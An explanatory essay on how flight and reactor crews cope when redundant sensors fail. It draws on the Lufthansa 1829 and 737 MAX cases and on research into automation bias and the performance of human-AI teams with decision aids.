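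The angle at which the stall protection acts falls as the aircraft gets closer to the speed of sound. As the A321 accelerated, it fell to 4.2°, below the frozen reading. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the computers calculated that the aircraft was 0.3° past the threshold and commanded the nose down. He pulled the sidestick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The commander took over after about 45 seconds, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at around 27,000 feet, after the aircraft had lost some 4,000 feet.

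The frozen sensors falsely indicated a stall here, whereas at Perpignan they had hidden a real one. Designers can build a reactor's trip circuit so that a dead relay counts as a vote for shutdown. They can't do the same for this sensor, because no single frozen value is safe at every speed.

About a minute after the dive began, the computers rejected the third sensor, the only one still working. BFU describes the test they applied. The computers average the three readings and reject any unit whose value is too far from the average. If two sensors are stuck at angle *f* and the true angle is *t*, the average is (2*f* + *t*) ÷ 3. The healthy reading is then two-thirds of the gap between *f* and *t* away from the average, and the frozen ones are only one-third away:

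| True angle | Frozen readings | Average | Frozen sensors differ by | Healthy sensor differs by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0° | 4.5° and 4.5° | 4.0° | 0.5° | 1.0° |
| 1.5° | 4.5° and 4.5° | 3.5° | 1.0° | 2.0° |
| 9.0° | 4.5° and 4.5° | 6.0° | 1.5° | 3.0° |

The healthy sensor therefore always reaches the rejection limit first. Even before it was rejected, the control calculations did not use its readings, because they use only units 1 and 2 while the computers accept both. The XL Airways aircraft probably had the same logic, in which case its one good sensor could not have triggered the protection either.

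### Fifty-five minutes of troubleshooting

The commander had to hold the stick more than halfway back to keep the aircraft level. The crew compared their speed with the values in the handbook and concluded that it was correct. They found no procedure that fitted the situation. They reset two of the flight computers, one after the other, but this didn't help, so they began exchanging text messages with the airline's technicians.

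The aircraft's fault message identified sensor 3. The technicians suggested looking up all three readings and, if necessary, switching off the third air data unit, which processes that sensor's signal. The crew did so at 08:36. Nothing changed, because the computers were already not using its data, and the crew switched the unit back on.

After reviewing the readings, the technicians wrote at 08:52 that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen, and that the crew could switch off both units if the problem continued. Five minutes later they added that switching off unit 2 alone might be enough. The crew switched off unit 2 at 08:59. The flight controls changed to a mode without the faulty protection, the commander could release the stick, and the autopilot worked again. The aircraft landed safely 50 minutes later.

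This was good use of discretion, but the flight crew had help from people on the ground, who worked out the diagnosis from the numbers. The first attempt followed the fault message and targeted the healthy unit. It did no harm only because the step was reversible and that unit was already out of use. The successful step removed the function that depended on the bad sensors, rather than returning control to the good one.

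The crew had 55 minutes partly because the commander could hold the aircraft level. The European aviation regulator, EASA, states in *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0135R3* (2018) that in the worst case, even holding the stick fully back cannot stop the nose from dropping.

### How the crew's choice became a procedure

On 8 December 2014, 33 days after the flight, Airbus told airlines that crews should switch off two of the three air data units if two or three sensors were stuck at the same angle and the nose kept dropping. EASA made this an emergency procedure the next day, effective 11 December, according to the listing for its *2014-0266-E* (2014). The FAA (2015) also made such a procedure mandatory for the larger A330 and A340.

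The crew had switched off one unit, which was enough because the computers had already rejected another. The rule instead requires pilots to switch off two, which leaves only one whatever the computers have decided. Pilots can do this without knowing which sensors are stuck, so the engineers had removed the need for a diagnosis, which had taken technicians and most of an hour.

The simplification removes the aircraft's stall protection, and the unit left on may be one with a frozen sensor. AIN's *EASA Issues AD for A320/330/340 Flight Manuals* (2014) notes that a risk of false stall warnings remains.

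A 2012 thread on a pilots' forum, *A320 OEB Blocked AOA probes*, reproduces what appears to be an Airbus bulletin about an earlier flight on which all the sensors stuck. The bulletin also includes an instruction to keep one unit on if the pilots can't hold the nose up. If the copy is genuine, a suitable response had existed for nearly two years, yet the Lufthansa crew searched their handbook without finding one. A written response is useful only if it is in the handbook the crew uses, under a description they will recognise.

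Airbus always regarded the new procedure as provisional. In 2015 EASA ordered airlines to replace the captain's and first officer's sensors, within as little as four months for some aircraft, with a Thales model designed to cope better with heavy rain. Another directive, on the US Department of Transportation's website, required flight-computer software that is better at detecting stuck sensors, including several at once. By March 2018, EASA allowed airlines to delete the emergency procedure from the manuals of aircraft with suitable sensors and software. Those aircraft now automatically handled the decision that the procedure had taken from crews a little over three years earlier.

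The case supports discretion, because the procedure owes a good deal to people who acted when their handbook had nothing to offer. It also supports fixed responses, because within weeks every A320 crew had the answer, including crews who would not have had 55 minutes. The sequence depended on the crew's report and the sensor readings kept by the flight recorder, which let engineers find out why the step had worked before they made it a rule.

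### Boeing 737 MAX: a rule that relied on one sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but its original MCAS flight-control software used only one on any flight. If that sensor indicated too large an angle while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down, and could do so repeatedly. One sensor gave false high readings on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

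The other sensor was working each time. Software comparing the two sensors could not have identified the faulty one by majority vote, but it would have detected a large disagreement. The pilots could see different speeds and altitudes on their two sets of instruments, and a stall warning was shaking one of the control columns. They had little information linking these signs to the stabiliser. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and on most of the fleet an alert for disagreement between the sensors did not work.

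The day before the Lion Air accident, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they used the cut-out switches to cut power to the stabiliser's electric motor and flew on to Jakarta. After the accident, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that directed crews to the existing procedure for using those switches. The Ethiopian crew used them, but their aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand, and after they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

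An action that saved one flight may therefore fail as a standard procedure if the procedure doesn't ensure the conditions the action depends on. In this case, the plane had to be flying slowly enough for the pilots to turn the manual wheel. The Airbus procedure was safer in this respect because flipping two switches takes no strength.

Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5° or more. MCAS also now acts only once for each high reading, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Switching it off is a sensible default when nobody can tell which sensor is right and the aircraft can fly without the function. Acting on whichever reading indicates more danger, the usual caution in runtime assurance, would have repeated the original mistake, because lowering the nose is itself dangerous near the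 ground.

### Failures that nobody investigates

All four events are famous because something went badly wrong or nearly did. When two good sensors outvote a bad one, the flight continues and nobody writes a report. Suppose, with invented figures, that in a million flights a single sensor goes wrong 3,000 times and two sensors freeze at similar angles 10 times. A crew that always trusted the sensor that disagreed with the other two would be wrong in 99.7% of those disagreements.

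A list of accidents contains the 10 and leaves out most of the 3,000, so it can show that voting sometimes rejects the correct channel, and how, but not that voting is a poor rule. BFU tried to get a better idea of the frequencies by collecting airlines' analyses of how often single sensors had given a constant reading that didn't fit the flight. The airlines' methods differed, though, and when BFU published its interim report it had not yet worked out how likely a similar incident was.

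Other accidents could support the opposite conclusion. In 2009, ice blocked the speed probes of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the computers correctly rejected the unreliable data, disengaged the autopilot and changed to a mode with fewer protections. A similar change of mode saved Lufthansa 1829, but the startled Air France crew lost control. The Lufthansa pilots were already flying by hand and had time to ask what the change would do. That may explain much of the difference, but two flights are too few to be sure.

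No one can rerun these events with a different decision-maker, either. An AI agent with access to all three sensor histories would plausibly have noticed sooner that two vanes had stopped moving, but it is just as plausible that an agent built on the accepted readings would have believed them.

### What false readings do to reactor crews

Experiments avoid some of these problems. In December 2025 the US regulator, the NRC, published *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, a review of such experiments and of operating events, written mainly by staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory. O'Hara, Gunther and Martinez-Guridi (2010) had published an earlier version, *The Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems on Human-system Interfaces*, in which "degraded" covered everything from a minor loss of function to complete failure. The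 NRC put the resulting design guidance into use in 2020 and released the full review later to preserve the knowledge behind the guidance.

In the most relevant experiment, published in 2019 and run by the Halden laboratory, two professional crews each went through five simulated accidents, four of which included missing or false readings. The crews detected the bad instruments in most of the scenarios. When they missed some, they were concentrating on other parts of the accident or on the details of the procedure.

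When crews succeeded, someone had usually pointed out a suspicious reading to everyone, and the crew then checked it against other instruments. Sometimes they tested a reading by doing something that should have changed it, such as opening a valve, and saw that it stayed the same. This works even when every copy of an instrument has the same fault, in which case voting fails. It isn't always safe, because opening a valve during an accident has other effects.

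Crews that spotted the fault still needed extra time to identify it, and false readings led crews into the wrong procedures. Usually, the crews were confused at first and responded more slowly. With only two crews, the researchers made no statistical comparison, so the study shows how crews detect a false reading but not how often they do.

A larger experiment by Reising and Sanderson, which NRC describes in detail, illustrates why a false reading can be convincing. A tank might have one sensor for its level and one for its outflow, with a display that calculates the inflow from those two readings. If the level sensor drifts upwards, the calculated inflow rises too, and the operator sees a consistent picture of a tank filling up. A third sensor on the inlet pipe would reveal the fault, because the level would appear to rise while the measured inflow and outflow stayed equal.

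In one study, 44 students ran a simulated pasteurising plant with either a conventional display or a graphical one that showed how the readings were related. Half of the students with each display had the full set of sensors, and half had a reduced set with calculated values. Students with the graphical display and all the sensors did best. In the other three groups, fewer than half of the diagnoses were correct. The graphical display with the reduced set gave the worst results, evidently because a display that makes relationships clear also makes false ones clear.

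When a plant has lost some instruments, software can fill the gap with calculated values. This is more worrying than the loss itself, because the screen may look complete even though the crew has lost a way to catch the next fault. The NRC recommends that designers mark calculated values differently from measured ones, but concedes that this will get harder as more of the values displayed in digital control rooms are calculated.

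### How far the evidence goes

Most of the other experiments in the review also used students and very simple plants. In some, the researchers added noise to every sensor at once, which is unlikely in practice. In one earlier study that included professional operators, a single failed sensor out of 35 made a graphical display very hard to interpret, but the researchers did not analyse how much sensor failures affected the operators' results. NRC accepts that skilled crews in real control rooms may behave quite differently. The review therefore gives good reasons to expect trouble, but no usable figure for how often a crew will pick the wrong channel.

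One analysis in the review covered 322 events from 20 years of digital system operating records. Of these, 27 involved a shared defect in a safety system. In 18 of the 27, the defect affected only some channels or subsystems, and the rest could still do the job. Some redundancy therefore survived in two-thirds of these cases, which is reassuring for ordinary faults but not for a rule that assumes the remaining channels are sound.

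Individual events show what the crews were up against:

- At one plant, the main alarm panel locked up, and the crew didn't notice for over an hour. An operator finally saw an alarm on a printer while the matching window on the panel stayed dark.
- At St. Lucie Unit 2 in Florida, in 2006, software calculated the feedwater flow as slightly too low, which made the reactor's power look lower than it was. An operator then raised it above the licensed limit.
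- In 2007, a failed diode started emergency cooling at an American reactor that didn't need it. The crew recognised the signal as false but could not reset one of the two trains, and had no written guidance for that. A relief valve opened about 50 times, and some 2,800 gallons (10,600 litres) of coolant ended up in the containment basement.

The crew in the last case knew which signal to distrust but could not act on this from the control room. They relied partly on their own skill. Help from others was mixed, because technicians following a troubleshooting sheet put the safety logic into a wrong configuration before someone caught the error.

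The Halden operators also reported less trust in displays that had given them false information than in displays with information missing. That reaction is sensible, but it comes only after a crew has found the fault. Until then, operators trust a false reading as much as a true one, and NRC notes that plants teach them to believe their instruments.

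## Whether decision support improves operators' choices

Software that compares every reading with all the others could help a crew find a false one before it misleads them. If the crew still makes the decision, using such software seems a safe middle course between a fixed rule and an AI agent that controls the plant. Its safety depends on whether operators accept good advice and reject bad advice, which researchers have been measuring since the 1990s.

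### From showing data to acting unless vetoed

Decision support can do four jobs, and each leaves the operator a different way to catch a mistake:

| What the software does | Example with a suspect sensor | What the operator must do to catch an error |
|---|---|---|
| Shows data | Plots all four channels on one screen | Notice a reading that is wrong or missing |
| Diagnoses | Reports that channel D has drifted | Check channel D against other instruments |
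| Recommends | Advises the crew to trip channel D | Check the diagnosis and whether tripping suits it |
| Acts unless vetoed | Trips channel D in 60 seconds unless the crew cancels | Make the same checks within 60 seconds |

The operator has the final say in every row, but in the last row an operator who is busy with something else approves the action by doing nothing.

### An aid that was right about most events

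*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the participants as 80 student volunteers. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

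Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 such events. For half the students, an automated aid announced the events and told them how to respond, but it missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers had told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were.

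| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 comes from subtracting the other figures from the total.) Over all 100 events, students with the aid did better than those without it. The 1999 abstract's claim that people without the aid outperformed those with it is true of the 12 events the aid got wrong.

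The students made both errors that define automation bias: they missed problems the aid failed to announce (errors of omission) and followed instructions that their instruments contradicted (errors of commission). The aid raised their score by about 13 percentage points on events it handled correctly and lowered it by about 52 points on events it handled incorrectly. If the students had kept relying on the aid to the same extent, it would have stopped improving their overall score once it got one in five events wrong.

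They underrated the aid, estimating its reliability at about 82%, though it gave correct notice 94% of the time and correct instructions equally often. Even so, they followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of the participants followed all six. Knowing that an aid makes mistakes evidently doesn't make people check it, at least among undergraduates whose attention is mostly on a joystick task.

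### More automation, harder recovery

Software that does more of a job may leave its user less able to take over. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They named it the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall farther. Their 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the software by how much of the job each did, then calculated the correlation, from −1 to 1, between rank and people's performance.

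More automation correlated with better routine performance (0.51) and with worse performance when the software broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). The second correlation was −0.90 in six experiments that compared software that only analysed information with software that also chose the action. This suggests that the risky step is going from diagnosing to recommending, but the evidence is weak because the individual results imply that only two of the six experiments measured recovery from a breakdown.

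The failures in those experiments were also easier to handle, because the software stopped working and people knew they had lost it, as with the blank displays at Forsmark. Wrong advice is harder to notice, like a frozen sensor. In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for the degree-of-automation trade-off with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator and did not find it. In a later exchange, they argue that complex plants differ in kind from simple systems, so nobody can deduce operators' performance from laboratory results. Wickens and colleagues reply that the simulator study was not a proper test. One null result doesn't prove that the effect is absent in real control rooms, but it is a good reason not to assume that the effect is as large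 in licensed crews as in students.

### Recent trials in control rooms and cockpits

The recent experiment most similar to a crew working with failed equipment used a simulated formaldehyde plant. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) divided 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four equal groups. The first group had basic controls. Each later group had everything the previous one had plus one more aid: the second had a system that filtered out unimportant alarms, the third had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had an AI adviser. Comparing the last two groups therefore isolates the effect of the AI.

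The faults resembled those that crews face under partial redundancy. In one scenario, the main nitrogen supply to a tank failed, and the operator had to switch to a backup that was slow to start. In the hardest scenario, a failure in temperature control set off a flood of alarms, and the operator had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating or shutting down. The researchers varied the fault and the kind of support, but not whether the advice was right, so the study can't show the effect of wrong advice.

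Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, compared several degrees of automation in a simulated steam-generator task. High automation and a scheme called consensual operation did best overall. This fits the finding that more automation helps routine work, but it does not show how operators would cope if the automation failed.

*AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) tested cockpit guidance from a language model on eight pilots in virtual reality. The pilots flew with a checklist and error correction only, with guidance in a random form (such as text or audio), or with guidance that adapted to them. These conditions again varied how pilots received the guidance, not whether it was correct, and eight pilots would be too few to measure the effect of rare errors.

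*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a display that gives a crew several possible diagnoses, each with a level of confidence. It also shows the reasons for a diagnosis, the time left before a reactor trip, and a check on whether instrument readings are valid. Cho and Lee warn that AI diagnosis is sensitive to false signals from failed instruments. The paper covers the display's design and does not report a trial with operators.

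A more informative trial could borrow its design from *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment on identifying friendly and hostile aircraft. Participants classified each aircraft, then received a recommendation that was right or wrong and came with high or low confidence. Giving licensed crews the same four combinations during a sensor failure would measure both the benefit of good advice and the harm from bad advice.

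### What wrong advice does to experts

Medical researchers have measured that harm more directly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of suggested ratings. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

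| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings normally | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect considerably, but wrong suggestions still misled very experienced readers in a task from their own profession. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* similarly reports that advice on ear infections was most likely to mislead medical students and, on balance, did not mislead doctors with at least 11 years of experience.

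Support that comes before the decision can have the same effect. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when the software's diagnosis was correct and in 40.0% when it was wrong. Their confidence did not vary with the software's accuracy, so a supervisor would have learned little by asking how sure they were.

Other results are milder. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) did better overall with AI, and automation bias in its purest form occurred at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, though it may have made the errors more serious. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal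 would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on their own kind of work.

Licensed crews may therefore resist bad advice better than students do. But the experiments also used aids that were wrong unusually often, so that participants would encounter enough errors to measure. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of medical emergencies, set the aid's accuracy at 75% for this reason. A crew whose aid has been right for two years has had much less reason to doubt it, and might check it less than the radiologists did.

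### Teams of people and AI, on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. This shortfall was slightly larger, at 0.27, in tasks where people chose among a fixed set of options, as operators do when deciding whether to restore, bypass or trip a channel.

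*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the shortfall disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023, but the latest figures count against the idea that newer systems are solving the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which puts the average aided person ahead of about 70% of unaided people. However, they fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations.

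Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the newer analysis tested the AI alone, so the second figure is much less certain than the first. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they regard as a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability.

Operators of American power reactors must make the decisions themselves, so a plant considering an AI adviser should compare its crew's performance with and without it. On average, the advice helps. Someone choosing between an adviser and an agent that acts alone should compare the advised crew with the better of the crew alone and the AI alone. When the AI is the better of those two, this comparison favours the agent, though only on average and on tasks that researchers have tested.

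One set of experiments in the 2024 review suggests why people working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone. The AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone were right about 55% of the hotel reviews and 81% of the birds. With the AI, they reached 69% on the hotel reviews, which was worse than the AI alone, and 90% on the birds, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

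Partial redundancy complicates this because whether the software or the crew performs better may depend on the state of the plant. The software could be better than the crew at diagnosing ordinary faults but worse once a sensor has failed. The crew would then need to recognise which situation it was in, and the same difficulty limits an escape clause.

Some teams of people and AI do better than either would alone. In the inventory experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who received a language model's recommendation scored 0.534, against 0.484 for the better of the model alone and people alone. This gain of about 10% is unlikely to be due to chance, according to the researchers' test. However, people order stock repeatedly and can learn from the results, whereas few operators see the same rare failure twice.

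### Right 95% of the time

Suppose an operator without help makes the right choice in 85% of cases. With an adviser that is right 95% of the time, the operator chooses correctly 97% of the time when the advice is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. These figures are invented, but the drop from 85% to 40% is similar to the one for very experienced radiologists.

In 1,000 cases, the operator alone makes 150 wrong choices. With the adviser, there are 28.5 wrong choices in the 950 cases with good advice and 30 in the other 50. The overall success rate rises from 85% to about 94%, even though it falls by more than half in the 5% of cases where the advice is wrong. (The software alone would be right in 95%, so the team falls just short of its better member, as in the meta-analyses.)

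If bad advice came at random, this would be an excellent bargain. But an adviser that reads the plant's sensors is more likely to be wrong when a sensor is wrong. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 cases involve a false reading and that 32 of the 50 pieces of bad advice fall in those cases:

| State of the instruments | Cases | Bad advice | Right choices without the adviser | Right choices with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
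| All sound | 960 | 18 | 816 (85%) | 921 (96%) |
| One giving a false reading | 40 | 32 | 34 (85%) | 21 (51%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 850 (85%) | 942 (94%) |

The totals are the same as before, so a test that measured only average accuracy would not show the difference. If a plant runs for two days with an undetected false reading, all its operators' decisions in that time fall in the second row, where the adviser does harm. If a wrong choice in that row does ten times as much damage as one made with sound instruments, the 1,000 cases produce 204 units of damage with the operator alone and about 234 with the adviser.

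The 85% in the second row overstates how well the unaided operator would do, because a false reading misleads people too. But the adviser would still do harm unless that figure fell below 51%. The 51% may also be too high, because an operator who checks bad advice against the false reading that caused it will find that they agree.

When an operator and a decision aid rely on the same faulty sensor, the decision appears to rest on two judgements, but both can be wrong for the same reason, which makes this a common-cause failure. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) analyses the general problem mathematically and finds that the correlation between the person's errors and the AI's sets a threshold for whether a team can outperform its better member. In a real case, on Lufthansa 1829, two frozen sensors outvoted sensor 3, the only one still working, so the aircraft's fault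 message identified sensor 3.

### Showing how sure the software is

The 2024 meta-analysis found that displaying the AI's confidence, which could warn operators when its advice is doubtful, made no significant difference to team performance, and neither did explanations. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat such associations as ideas for further experiments, not as proof of cause.

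An AI's confidence can help if it separates right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared versions of an AI that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated the two. The researchers scored this from 0.5, where confidence is no guide, to 1, where it is always higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Each 0.1 increase in this score added about 2 percentage points to the human-AI team's advantage over its better member.

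Software trained on data from healthy sensors may still report high confidence when one fails. If two vanes freeze at the same angle, their readings agree, so a program could report very high confidence in a wrong answer. Cho and Lee's separate check on the instruments is a better safeguard than confidence alone, provided that it doesn't depend on the same sensor vote.

Showing operators what the automation is doing has also had mixed results. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments on this. It helped with automation of individual components, but not with automation that took over the steps of a procedure, which is closer to what an AI agent would do.

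### Asking the operator to judge first

A plant could have the crew record its own diagnosis before the software shows its own. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* used this order with people reading medical images. After the feedback, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. On these figures, the feedback improves accuracy overall if the AI is right in more than about 26% of cases.

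In the example, where the adviser is wrong in 32 of 40 cases with a false reading, the same changes would lower the operator's accuracy in such cases by about 1 percentage point instead of 34. That is encouraging, but the study measured the same people before and after they saw the advice. To show that judging first made the difference, researchers would need to compare them with people who saw the advice from the start. When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy also fell by 9.6 points, twice the drop for the whole group, and their overall accuracy fell on images that showed disease.

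Judging first also makes people less willing to accept good advice. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* were reluctant to change their first assessment whether or not the AI was right. This drawback may be acceptable for a crew with hours to decide what to do about a lost channel. Judging first is less suitable during an accident, because it takes time and a wrong first judgement may be hard to correct.

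### Training people on the aid's failures

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accurate expectations of a system among the possible remedies for automation bias. In Skitka's first experiment, expectations were already lower than the aid deserved and the bias remained. Her second experiment, with 144 students, tested more specific training. Each student or pair of students faced six wrong instructions:

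- Those told that they could check the aid followed 3.84 of the six on average.
- Those told that they must check it followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement.
- Those who also learned about the two kinds of automation error followed 2.59, a reduction of about a third.

None of the training reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid was silent. Neither adding the word "verify" to every instruction nor adding a second person affected either kind of error, although the second person also had arithmetic problems to solve. Control-room crews are larger and better trained than these pairs, but they have other work too, so a plant shouldn't assume that one member will catch what another has accepted.

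Skitka then gave other students written scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and told them how reliable each was. With both sources in plain view, students showed no general preference for the computer. Those in the flight task had probably followed wrong instructions because they didn't look at the gauges, not because they trusted the gauges less. A display could therefore put any reading that contradicts the advice right beside it. In a scenario about a reactor that might be overheating, however, students' preferences varied widely, with some favouring the computer and others the gauges.

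Students who imagined driving a car were also more inclined to follow whichever source told them to act, as long as acting was safe. If operators share this tendency, they may be more willing to accept bad advice to isolate a working pump than bad advice to leave a faulty one running.

### Dividing the work

In most of these experiments, the software and the person made the same decision, one after the other. A plant could instead give them different parts of the decision. Software might compare all the instruments and list the disagreements, while the crew decides which channel to believe and what to do. This would limit the software to analysis, which is safer than having it make recommendations, if the distinction between them is real.

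In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided work in advance. The average gain was small and could have been due to chance. Their 2026 analysis found that teams with some division of labour did better, compared both with people alone and with the better partner alone. This evidence is exploratory and comes from tasks unlike running a reactor. The arrangement could also fail if the crew relied on the software's list and the frozen sensor wasn't on it. In the first flight experiment, students with the aid missed about 40% of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 3% of them.
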